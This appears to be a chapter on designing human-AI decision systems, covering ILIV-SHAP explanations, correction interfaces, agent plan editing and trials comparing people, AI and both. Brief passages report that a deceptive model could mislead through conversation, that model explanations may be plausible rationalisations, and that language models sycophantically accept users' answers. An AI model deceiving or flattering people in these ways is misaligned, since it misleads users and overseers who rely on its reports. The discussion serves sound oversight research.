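None of the Colorado teams saw the reasons for a score, but many other systems provide them. A common method is SHAP, which uses the Shapley value to calculate how far each feature moved a prediction above or below the average. For a house, it might show that the lack of a fireplace lowered the estimated price by $13,300. That describes the model, but it may not help someone much if they already know the house has no fireplace.

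Guo and colleagues start from what the person's own judgement leaves out. Their measure for a single case extends the idea of information gain, which is an average over all cases:

value of this prediction = expected payoff with the prediction and the person's judgement − expected payoff with the person's judgement alone.

Both terms are averages over the cases in which the model makes this particular prediction, and both assume an ideal decision maker. Suppose houses people value at $160,000 sell for $160,000 on average. The model estimates one of them at $135,000, and past houses with these two estimates sold for $140,000 on average. With prices in thousands of dollars, changing the estimate from 160 to 140 lowers the expected squared error by 20², or 400. For another house valued at $160,000, the model estimates $158,000 and similar houses sold for $159,000 on average, so the prediction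 lowers the expected squared error by only 1. The buyer should therefore pay attention to the first prediction but could ignore the second with little loss of accuracy.

The explanation method, ILIV-SHAP, then divides this value among the features. It hides some of the features, works out what the model would predict on average without them, and calculates what that less informed prediction would be worth to someone who already has the human judgement. It repeats this for different combinations, and a feature's score is the average value it adds:

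φᵢ = average of [value with feature i − value without feature i].

ILIV-SHAP averages with the same weights as ordinary SHAP, but it divides up the improvement that the prediction could make to the person's decision among the features, rather than the prediction itself. It needs a record of human judgements to calculate what people have missed.

### An experiment with disguised features

Guo and colleagues tested the method with 421 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each participant valued 12 houses from six features, then revised the estimates after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers disguised two features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales, so participants could see the numbers but didn't know what they meant.

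The first model used all six features, with some noise added to keep it from being more accurate than the second, which used only the four features that participants could understand. Their average errors were almost the same, at 14.3 and 14.5 per cent, but the six-feature model contained more information that people lacked.

Participants saw the prediction alone, the prediction with ordinary SHAP values, or the prediction and SHAP values with highlights on the features that ILIV-SHAP identified as most useful to people. The researchers had collected estimates from a separate group of people to calculate the highlights. In one example, Feature Y came first in the list, although it lowered the prediction by only $6,200, less than the lack of a fireplace or the age of the house did.

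The table shows how far the participants' average error fell, in percentage points, once they had seen the model's output:

| Model and display | Fall in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six features, prediction alone | 5.96 | 5.50 to 6.42 |
| Six features, with SHAP | 5.88 | 5.47 to 6.28 |
| Six features, with SHAP and highlights | 6.94 | 6.50 to 7.38 |
| Four features, with SHAP and highlights | 5.31 | 4.80 to 5.83 |

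Ordinary SHAP values did no better than no explanation. The highlights improved the result by about one percentage point when the model had something to add.

The highlights may have done harm with the four-feature model. That model reduced error by an average of 5.96 points across all three displays. If the groups were about the same size, the two displays without highlights must have averaged a reduction of around 6.3 points, a point more than the display with them. They also did slightly better than the six-feature model did without highlights, even though that model used more features. So people seem to have benefited from the additional information only when the display highlighted it.

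Guo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because they created the gap in people's knowledge themselves. A real estate agent would know what the quality of materials means, but it's harder to identify what she overlooks. The highlights also reflected what people in general had missed, and an individual may have missed something else. A hospital would have to collect judgements from its own doctors, and collect them again as the doctors learned.

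The measure can also help an organisation choose between models before it designs any explanation. In a demonstration with chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues compared five models with radiologists' written reports, using blood tests as the outcome. Every model added information to the reports, and vice versa. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate models could buy the one that adds more to its radiologists' reports.

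### Why an explanation can mislead

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still support a bad decision. SHAP values for the pneumonia model would accurately show that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk, and a doctor who didn't know the reason might send the patient home with more confidence than if she had seen only the prediction. An explanation therefore protects against errors only when the reader knows enough to dispute it.

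Other explanations do not match the model's computation. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that ILIV-SHAP does not solve the foundational problems critics have found in SHAP. The concept names in one of Koh and colleagues' X-ray models are similarly misleading.

The risk is greater with language models because their explanations are easy to read. When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model generates more text. That text may describe what produced the answer, or it may be a plausible argument for an answer produced in some other way, and a user can't tell which from the quality of the writing. Suppose a model classifies the subject of a biography as a nurse and cites her experience of patient care. A developer can change "she" to "he" throughout and run the model again. If the answer changes to "doctor", the explanation left out something that affected the answer. The developer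 can also delete the sentence about patient care. If the answer stays the same, the stated reason was probably not necessary.

These tests need many examples, so developers should run them before release. A reviewer with a single case can check whether the cited fact is true and whether it supports the conclusion. This is easier if the explanation links to the original record. For example, a physician can quickly verify "The patient's blood sugar was high on 3 May" if it links to the laboratory result. "The overall clinical picture suggests elevated risk" may persuade her even though it cites no specific fact she can check.

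Explanations can also make double counting worse. If the AI highlights a shadow the radiologist has already seen, she may feel that a second expert has confirmed her reading. Designers can discourage this by including a note on the display that the AI examined the same image and had no access to the patient's history.

Explanations also take time to read. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a team's screening session lasts an hour. If the team has ten reports to consider, spending one extra minute reading an explanation for each takes a sixth of the session. Grimon and Mills draw on cognitive load theory, which distinguishes the effort a decision requires from the effort a badly organised task adds to it. On their account, the Colorado score helped because it reduced the second kind of effort. A page of feature values under every score could have added that effort back.

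### What a decision screen should show

These findings suggest a short screen, with everything else available to those who ask for it:

- Any fact about the case that the person may have missed, with a link to the record. She can check it herself, and it remains useful even if the prediction is wrong.
- The prediction, with the exact quantity that it refers to. "Chance of removal from home within two years" is harder to misread than "risk", which a worker could take to mean the chance that a child will be hurt.
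- A probability based on past cases, in large type. In Colorado, a score of 15 meant a 14 per cent chance of removal and a score of 20 meant 48 per cent. The screen gave these percentages in a corner, and the teams seem to have discussed only the scores, which make 15 look much closer to 20 than it is.
- The most important information that the model did not receive, such as today's allegation or the patient's history. This tells the person where her own knowledge is most likely to matter.
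- A warning when the case belongs to a group for which the model often fails. General advice about a model's limits is easy to forget by the time it applies.
- One or two features that matter to the prediction and that people usually overlook. The designer should leave this out if the model adds little to what people already know, or if a test with users shows no improvement over the prediction alone.

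## Build the exchange in both directions

A decision screen shows a person information from the AI, and a comment box beside it can send information back. For this to be an exchange, each side must also be able to see how the other interpreted its message and correct any misreading.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's model gives a patient with heart failure a 35 per cent risk of readmission within 30 days. The screen shows that the model has no data on her care at home. A nurse types that the patient's sister has moved in, and the risk falls to 22 per cent. The hospital arranges home visits only for patients whose risk is above 25 per cent, so the patient loses hers. But the system recorded the sister as a full-time carer, when she is at home only in the evenings. It didn't show the nurse this entry, so she had no chance to correct it. With the right hours, the risk would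 have been 28 per cent, and the patient would have kept her visits.

The nurse can also misread the system. In a hurry, she might take "no data on home care" to mean "no home care" and order help that the patient already has.

### How people check that they understand each other

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people deal with such misunderstandings in conversation. Two people's common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and know they share. To add to it, one person presents something, and the other then gives evidence of having understood it.

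Some evidence of understanding is stronger than other evidence. A listener may not notice a remark, may mishear it, or may hear every word and still miss the meaning, and a nod doesn't always reveal which. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, Groucho Marx tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr Jones, and Chico asks where he should meet him. Chico's question shows that he has misunderstood, which a nod would have hidden. When the exact words matter, people often repeat them. Callers to British directory enquiries, for example, read the telephone number back to the operator more than 70 per cent of the time.

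By this standard, the message "Comment saved" is weak evidence, because it shows only that the nurse's words arrived. A fluent paraphrase from a language model may not be much better, because the model could restate her note correctly while another part of the system stores "full-time". The screen should therefore display the stored value and its effect on the risk.

Checking takes effort, and people do only as much as the purpose requires. Clark and Brennan argue that speakers try to minimise the combined work of both partners. A speaker may offer a rough description and let the listener fix it, because composing a perfect one would take longer.

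Software can divide the work in a similar way. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out principles for mixed initiative, in which a person and an automated service can each start or redirect the work. Its example is LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the expected benefits and drawbacks, it did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit. If the email gave no clear time, LookOut opened the most relevant week of the calendar instead of guessing an hour. The hospital's system could likewise record "Her sister has moved in" as "some help, hours unknown" and let the nurse make the entry more precise.

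The theory of common ground comes from human conversation. *Unconfounding Common Ground*, a paper in *Discourse Processes*, objects to the method of some of the experiments behind the theory. It argues that an experimenter has to keep the information constant and vary only whether people share it, because otherwise a simpler theory may explain the result. A hospital could test its screen this way by having two groups of nurses enter the same facts and showing only one group how the system interpreted them.

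### A hospital discharge, step by step

With a better screen, the nurse's correction might go like this:

1. The system displays its estimate and the assumptions behind it. The risk is 35 per cent, help at home is unknown, and the estimate uses the average for similar patients with no data.
2. The nurse selects the line about help at home and enters that the sister has moved in. Because she has selected a specific line, the system doesn't have to work out which part of the estimate she disputes.
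3. The system shows what changed. Help at home goes from "unknown" to "some, hours unknown", the risk goes from 35 to 30 per cent, and the home visit stays in place. It asks for the hours, because full-time help would cancel the visit.
4. The nurse enters "evenings only, until 30 November". The risk becomes 28 per cent, and she confirms the entry.
5. The system records the correction, including where it came from and when it stops applying.

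Any change in the risk must be based on past cases. If the model has no feature for help at home, a language model attached to it could easily produce a plausible new percentage that no data supports. In that case, the risk should stay at 35 per cent, with a note that the estimate doesn't account for the sister. The nurse could enter her own adjustment, as the shop manager did for the festival, or take the sister into account when she plans the discharge.

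A correction record for this patient might contain the following:

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Help at home: from "unknown" to "evenings only" | Lets someone reverse it |
| Source | Ward nurse, told by the patient on 3 November | Shows who could check it |
| Status | Reported, not verified | Prevents a report from passing as an observation |
| Scope | This patient only | Keeps the fact out of other cases |
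| Expiry | 30 November, or a change of address | Stops the system from using it too long |
| Effect | Risk from 35 to 28 per cent; visit unchanged | Allows a later review |

People can also repair a system's understanding without words. In *Interpretability as a Dynamic of Human-AI Interaction*, Thieme, Cutrell and colleagues (2020) worked with eight blind or low-vision people on a headset that identifies people nearby. The system could usually detect a body, but it needed a clear view of the face to name the person. When it detected someone it could not name, it played a woodblock sound whose pitch changed if the wearer's head was too high or too low. The wearer could then re-aim the camera.

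Wearers could also compare the system's outputs. One participant heard that Martin had been nearby ten seconds earlier and that an unknown person was there now. When the system then named Martin again and counted three people in total, the participant concluded that the unknown person had been Martin. Thieme and colleagues describe a design process rather than a controlled test, so their account shows how wearers can resolve such errors but not how often they succeed.

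### Explanations that users can correct

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) reported an early controlled test of explanations that users could edit. In explanatory debugging, a system shows its prediction and the reasons for it, and the user corrects both. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looked like an email program and sorted messages into folders for hockey and baseball. It showed which words had influenced each prediction, and how much. Users could add or remove words and drag a bar to give a word more weight. Arrows and shading then marked every prediction that had changed, and users could undo any edit to the words.

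The classifier estimated the probability of a word w in a folder c as

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF).

F is the number of times the word appears in the folder's training messages, and p is a small number of imaginary appearances, normally 1. The sums run over all the words the system uses. When a user dragged a word's bar upwards, the system increased p for that word. Suppose the system uses ten words, which appear a total of 490 times in the hockey folder, including four for "goalie". The probability of "goalie" is 5/500, or 1 per cent. If the user raises its p to 11, the probability becomes 15/510, or 2.9 per cent.

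If the folder then grew tenfold and p stayed at 11, the correction would lose most of its effect. The probability of "goalie" would be 1.04 per cent, compared with 0.84 per cent without it. EluciDebug avoided this by increasing the imaginary appearances in proportion to the real ones.

The researchers recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Each had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that started with ten labelled messages and had 1,185 unlabelled ones available. Forty people used the full prototype, and the other 37 used a version with no explanations, in which they could only label messages. F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1.

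| | Labels only | Explanations and edits |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 182 | 47 |
| F1 of the classifier people worked with | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 when recalculated with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of how the system worked, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People with explanations got about twice as much improvement from each action and did not report a heavier workload. On average, they removed 7.4 of the system's ten original words and added 34.5 of their own. But labelling worked better when the classifier could use every word, because the labelling group had labelled almost four times as many messages. Where labels are easy to get, a designer may do better to collect many of them.

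The experiment can't separate the benefit of seeing explanations from the benefit of being able to edit words, because one group had both and the other had neither. EluciDebug's explanations of how folder size affected its predictions also failed, since most people in both groups answered none of the questions about this correctly. The task was also easy for people to correct, because most people know which sport has goalies. A nurse correcting a model about a patient's home is more likely to be wrong.

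Researchers are still developing the idea. *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (Dix, 2025) describes a system that lets users mark which features of their examples matter.

### A model that helps people understand it

EluciDebug showed the same kind of explanation to everyone. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should adapt its explanations during a conversation. They call a method agentic interpretability if, over several turns, the model actively helps a person understand how it behaves, using an estimate of what that person knows. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers study a model's internal parts.

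One of their examples is a chess program that has discovered a strategy no human knows. The program might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and then set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. In the hospital, a system might detect that a nurse keeps taking missing data to mean that no care was given, and explain the difference using one of her own patients as an example.

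Kim and colleagues offer hypothetical examples and no experiment, and they describe several limits themselves:

- The method depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive one could use the conversation to mislead, so they consider inspective methods a better fit for high-stakes safety work.
- A conversation may miss important behaviour, because it covers only what comes up.
- Models often don't know why they behave as they do. A model that handles long documents badly may not be able to warn anyone about it.
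- A model's estimate of the user can change its answers in subtle and unwanted ways.
- Evaluation is difficult because each person's replies change what the model does next, so no two users receive the same explanation.

They suggest testing whether people can predict the model's behaviour on new examples. A hospital could ask nurses to predict whether the model's risk estimate would rise or fall for 20 unfamiliar patients, before and after a conversation with the system. If their predictions did not improve, the conversation, however clear they found it, would have taught them little about the model.

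*Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses the same term differently, to mean statistical models that AI agents can read easily. Its tests use language models as the readers, and the paper acknowledges that it is unclear how well the results apply to people.

### Shared planning with an agent

A plan gives an agent and its user something specific to correct before the work begins. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, writes code and handles files. The agent first asks about anything unclear, then lists the steps of its plan in plain language. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes in a message, and the agent starts only after the user accepts the plan. In one example, the agent plans to buy a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. The request was clear, but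 the agent lacked a fact about how to carry it out.

The researchers tested the system on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and tools. A second language model simulated the user. In one version, this simulated user had extra information about each task, including a human-written solution plan.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% |
| With a simulated user that runs on a stronger model | 42.6% |
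| With a simulated user that has extra information | 51.9% |

The agent asked the informed user for help in only 10 per cent of tasks, so a little context seems to have helped a lot. However, the gain also includes work that the simulated user did for the agent. The user gave feedback on the plans, supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of tasks, when the agent had failed to give one, and accidentally revealed the correct answer in some others. Real users may know less than the simulated user, which had a written solution, but unlike it, they can step in at any time.

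In a separate study, 12 people ordered a pizza, collected recipes and compared ticket prices for an aquarium, all at the same time. Many edited the agent's plans to add their preferences. Several found that the agent followed the plans faithfully, but three were disappointed when it did not take up their changes. One said that "it seemed like it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Participants also asked to see more clearly how a plan had changed. The agent could have shown which steps it altered after each edit, so that users would notice when it had altered none.

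Systems can also ask for too much confirmation, though. Three participants found it excessive to have to approve a change they had asked for. A designer could show every change but ask for approval only when the new plan goes beyond the user's request or when a mistake would have serious consequences.

The participants already had some experience with AI agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which appears to report on the same 12 people, adds that they worked for a large technology company. Other users may find plans harder to judge. Mozannar and colleagues ran their evaluations in spring 2025 with GPT-4o and o4-mini. Newer models may follow edits more reliably, but users will still need a way to check whether their edits were followed.

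### What a "no" means

Corrections often become data for the next version of a model, so a badly designed button can lead the model to learn something false. Lee (2026), in *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, gives an example from Duolingo's English exam. A detector looks for headphones, which test takers may not wear, and a reviewer decides whether to flag the session. Sometimes the detector picks out a hearing aid because it looks like a headphone. The detector has worked as intended, but wearing a hearing aid is not a violation. If the reviewer has a single button, she presses "no" to protect the test taker, and the system records a detection error.

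Two questions keep these judgements apart. The last row below is an invented addition.

| Object on the video | Did the detector find a headphone-like object? | Is it a violation? | What one button records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hearing aid | Yes | No | No |
| Hair clip | No | No | No |

The single button gives the hearing aid and the hair clip the same label. Suppose 80 of 100 alerts are for headphones and 20 are for hearing aids. The detector would appear to have made 20 errors when it made none, and retraining on those labels could make it worse at spotting small earphones. If Duolingo later wants a detector to tell hearing aids from headphones, it can use the reviewers' notes on what the object was.

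The discharge screen should also separate the risk estimate from the recommendation. A nurse may cancel a home visit because the patient has refused it, even though the risk estimate is right. The system should prompt her to say whether she disputes the estimate or only the recommendation.

Approval can mislead as well. Lee points out that people sometimes accept an AI's output and then rewrite or delete it. A system that stops recording at acceptance would count these failures as successes, so it should compare what it proposed with what the user kept. Reviewers can also approve something false, as Duolingo's proctors did with half of the fabricated alerts under the original instructions. A developer who treated those approvals as correct would train the next detector on the proctors' mistakes. For the readmission model, whether the patient came back is a better training label than whether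 a nurse agreed with the score.

### Decide what the correction changes

A correction can change one case, a memory that the system consults in later cases, or the model itself, and corrections with wider effects need more evidence.

| What changes | Example | Who should approve it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This case | The sister is at home in the evenings | The nurse | Edit the patient's record |
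| A stored memory | The hospital pharmacy closes at noon on Sundays | The ward manager | Delete the entry |
| The model's training | Patients with no home-care data often have relatives who help | The developers, after checking outcomes | Retrain without the correction |

Memory suits facts that recur but may change. Magentic-UI can turn a finished task into a saved plan, which users can inspect, edit and attach to a new request. Mozannar and colleagues did not test this feature with users because their sessions lasted only an hour. A saved plan may carry an old assumption into a new case. During the aquarium task, the agent assumed that a participant did not live in Washington State, and residency affects the ticket price. If the participant corrected this and saved the plan, the agent might later apply the local price to a visitor. The system should therefore display any memory it retrieves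 among the assumptions, where the user can correct it.

Retraining needs many cases, and nurses' corrections are a poor sample. Nurses may mention relatives mostly when a high score surprises them, so a model trained on their notes would learn from an unusual group of patients. If the same correction keeps appearing, the hospital should ask every patient about help at home, as with blood thinners, and then retrain. It should also keep the original corrections as separate records, because one nurse's mistake is hard to remove from a trained model.

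### When the added context is wrong

A correct entry becomes false if circumstances change and nobody updates it. When the sister leaves on 30 November, the system should change help at home back to "unknown", because "none" would be another guess. EluciDebug was designed to keep corrections at full strength as new data arrived, which makes sense for the meaning of "goalie" but not for a temporary living arrangement. For facts without a natural end date, the person who enters them can set a review date.

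The sister also has an interest in what the hospital stores about her. The risk estimate depends on someone being there in the evenings, not on her name, her job or why she moved. The record should contain only what the decision requires, and the hospital should limit who can read it. Telling people what a system has detected gives them some control. Thieme and colleagues put a light on their headset that followed the nearest person and flashed green when the system identified them, so that bystanders could turn towards the camera or avoid it. Users also differ in what they will share. One Magentic-UI participant was unsure about giving the agent a postcode, while others wanted it to have their passwords.

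Two people may contradict each other, as when a social worker reports that the sister has already moved out. The system should keep both entries, with their sources and dates, because the newer one isn't always right, and ask someone who can check. It can also check whether the disagreement affects the decision. If the risk is 28 per cent with evening help and 40 per cent with none, the patient gets a home visit either way, and the visiting nurse can find out who lives there. Some disagreements are about policy instead of facts. If two doctors disagree about how much risk justifies a visit, checking the facts won't settle it, and the hospital has to decide whose view applies.

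The most difficult case is a confident user who is wrong. Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to always honour user feedback, because people stop giving it when a system ignores them. That was reasonable for EluciDebug, whose users were deciding how to sort their own messages. But a nurse's opinion does not determine whether a patient will return to hospital. Language models also tend to accept whatever answer a user proposes, as the earlier studies of sycophancy found.

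Suppose the nurse insists that the sister is at home all day, which would lower the estimated risk to 22 per cent and cancel the visit. But a home-care worker's log shows that nobody answered the door on two weekday mornings. The system can respect the nurse's feedback by recording her statement, showing her the log and explaining why the visit remains in place for now. She may have a good explanation, such as that the sister is deaf. If she has none, repeating the claim should not change the estimate.

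A hospital can test in advance how the system handles corrections, much as it would test reviewers with planted errors. It could enter true and false corrections into closed cases, repeating some of them several times in a more insistent tone, and count how many of each kind the system accepts. The results would also show whether the system accepts more false corrections when the user insists.

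## Measure whether the human role is worth its cost

A hospital could test every message between the nurse and the model and still not know whether the nurse should be involved at all. To find out, it has to compare the model alone, the nurse alone and the two together, each with and without the nurse's private information. The table gives invented results for heart-failure patients, as wrong predictions of readmission per 1,000 patients:

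| | Without information on home care | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 160 | 130 |
| Model alone | 110 | 90 |
| Nurse with the model | 112 | 98 |

The hospital gives the model this information by asking every patient a standard question and adding the answer to the data. In the bottom row, only the nurse has this information.

A nurse who knows about home care makes 130 errors alone and 98 with the model, so the hospital could truthfully report that AI cut her errors by a quarter. Together they also make fewer errors than the current model alone, which makes 110. Without the information about home care, she adds nothing to the model (they make 112 errors together), so her value comes from what she knows rather than from her second opinion. A model given the answer to the standard question would make only 90 errors, so the nurse's most useful job here is to ask that question.

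The house-price experiment produced results for every cell of such a table except the one for a model that could see the photographs. Comparing the joint result with the unaided person's result is enough only when the AI can't decide alone, for example because the law requires a human decision.

The hospital should count needless home visits and missed readmissions separately, because a needless visit wastes a morning while a missed readmission can endanger a patient. It should also break down both counts by patient group. The nurse's time should include reading the screen and answering the system's questions, even when she changes nothing. Appeals reveal some errors, but patients may file few appeals because they don't know how to object. The hospital therefore needs to check a random sample of cases for later harm, whether or not anyone complained.

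### What earlier experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and both together. To compare results on different scales, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

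People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on average. The table compares them with whichever of the two was better alone, so a positive number means complementarity:

| Experiments | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
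| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

One team in the collection used the same design for several tasks. When identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. A person made the final decision in nearly all the experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They also did not compare experiments by whether people had private information, so their averages can't show how much that information helps.

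These results come from earlier systems, most of which were not generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

The same researchers have since built a review that updates itself, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports a run from 26 October 2026 that covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results come from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and without that comparison a result can't show whether the person should have been involved.

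Joint results were better when people and AI did different parts of the work. This pattern is only an idea to test in future experiments, because studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The loss shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual of the 54 experiments behind it. The AI agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI model agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions made after a full reading about whether to include a paper. The review accepts only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models in it are probably no longer current.

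Neither average predicts how a particular hospital's system will perform. Both are a good reason to measure the AI alone.

### A randomised trial with judges

In most of these experiments the researchers knew the right answers, but a study of bail decisions has the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) partly overcame this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a study of Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person without a deposit. A risk score based on age and criminal history is used to recommend one or the other. The researchers showed judges the score and recommendation in a random half of cases, and analysed 1,891 first arrests.

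An example with invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each half:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, no misconduct | 600 | 610 |
| Released without bail, misconduct | 140 | 135 |
| Cash bail required | 260 | 255 |

Nobody knows how many of the people who had to post bail would have behaved well without it. But people were split at random, so each half should include about the same number who would behave well without bail. If judges with the score released ten more of these people per 1,000, they must have required needless bail from ten fewer. Releases followed by misconduct also fell by five per 1,000. The score therefore prevented 15 errors per 1,000 people, though the total number of errors remains unknown.

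The score never decided a case alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for its errors. If a judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail, the researchers could see how that person behaved. If both favoured bail, both were right or both were wrong, so the case doesn't affect the comparison. The uncertainty comes from people the score recommended releasing but the judge did not release, who made up 9 per cent of cases in one half of the trial and 7 per cent in the other. Roughly, the range runs from the result if all of them would have committed misconduct to the result if none would have.

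In the real trial, judges agreed with the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when they hadn't seen it and 75 per cent when they had. Their errors did not change significantly. The score alone would have required needless bail more often than the judges did. It would also have made significantly more errors overall when the outcome was a new violent crime. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts as the score, also made harsher decisions than the judges.

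Which arrangement is better depends on how bad each error is. For preventing missed court dates, the judges were clearly preferable if a needless bail order counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. For preventing violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the score alone was not clearly better at any of them.

This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that most bail judges did worse than an algorithm. But they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, while the Dane County study used the score's recommendations unchanged. A score can rank defendants well and still recommend bail for too many of them. A county with that problem should try a different cut-off before concluding that the score is worse than its judges.

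The results are also provisional, because they come from interim data on about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, which the researchers used mainly to illustrate their method. The version Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025 also uses interim data and reaches the same conclusions. Both versions count bail as correct whenever the person would have committed misconduct without it, whether or not bail would have prevented the misconduct.

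### Let the AI decide when it is confident

An organisation can delegate case by case, sending each one to the AI alone, to a person alone or to a person assisted by the AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out the best way to delegate cases in a fact-checking task and then tested it on new participants.

People recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers calibrated its probabilities, so if the AI gives a statement a probability x of being true, following the AI will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the share of such statements that people judge correctly after seeing x. The rule is then:

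automate the case if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise give it to a person.

To estimate V(x), the researchers showed 1,501 people the AI's probability for each of 30 statements and had them judge the statements. At a probability of 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the AI. But when the probability was below 33 or above 69 per cent, people did worse than if they had followed it. The researchers attribute this mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment also gave the AI too little weight, but for a different reason. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that they judged their own evidence about right but undervalued the AI's. Fact-checkers may therefore need feedback on their own accuracy, while radiologists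 need to learn more about the AI's.

In the second stage, new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements. The times below are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw:

| Arrangement | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| People without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
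| People with a simpler, three-level AI signal | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Having people judge every statement with the AI's help takes about 12 hours per 1,000 statements and is less accurate than using the AI alone. A manager who compared only people with and without the AI could miss this, because the AI improves people's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. The most accurate arrangement prevents 16 more errors per 1,000 statements than the AI alone and takes about five and a half hours, or 21 minutes per additional error prevented. Showing people the AI's probability in the uncertain cases made almost no difference, because a probability near 50 per cent contains little information.

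The method needs just one set of data to predict how well many different arrangements will perform, but it assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. That assumption was nearly true here, since all the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The prediction for people without the AI was too low, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people.

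The thresholds of 33 and 69 per cent apply only to this task. The participants were not professional fact-checkers, the statements had settled answers, and every error counted the same. A newer model that could search the web would need new thresholds, as would a hospital where missing a disease is worse than a false alarm.

Confidence is also a poor guide to missing context. The cinema formula would assign the same confidence to its prediction for the man with the broken leg as for anyone else with his habits, so this rule would never send his case to a person. Designers need another way to send such cases to a reviewer, such as a question asking applicants about recent changes in their circumstances, or a list of events that always trigger a review.

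### Work out which cases to review

The same reasoning works with money. An organisation should review a group of cases if

(AI's error rate − error rate after review) × cost of an error > cost of a review.

Suppose a model decides 1,000 insurance claims and makes 100 errors, 60 of them in the 200 claims where it is least confident. Each error costs $500, and reviewing a claim costs $10. In a trial, reviewers reduce the errors in the 200 uncertain claims from 60 to 40. In the other 800 claims, they correct some errors but introduce more, so the number rises from 40 to 55.

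| | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Review every claim | 95 | $47,500 | $10,000 | $57,500 |
| Review the 200 uncertain claims | 80 | $40,000 | $2,000 | $42,000 |

Reviewing only the uncertain claims costs $2,000 and saves $10,000 in errors, while reviewing every claim costs $10,000 and saves $2,500. Each review of an uncertain claim prevents a tenth of an error on average, which saves $50, so the review is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Reviewing confident claims would lose money even if reviewers worked for free, because it increases the total cost of errors.

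The insurer also has to pay for training and software out of the net saving of $8,000, and that saving may be less certain than it looks. If the insurer had measured the two error rates on separate random groups of 200 uncertain claims, the 95 per cent interval for the number of errors prevented would run from about 3 to 37. At the low end, reviews would save about $1,600 and cost $2,000. A larger trial would show whether reviews save more than they cost, and might be worth its price to an insurer with a million claims a year.

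### When to repeat the comparison

A new model or new data can reverse the result. If a new model makes only 35 errors in the 200 uncertain claims and reviewers still leave 40, the insurer spends $2,000 on reviews that add five errors. If reviewers were useful because they looked up repair invoices, they will lose that advantage when the insurer connects the invoices to the model.

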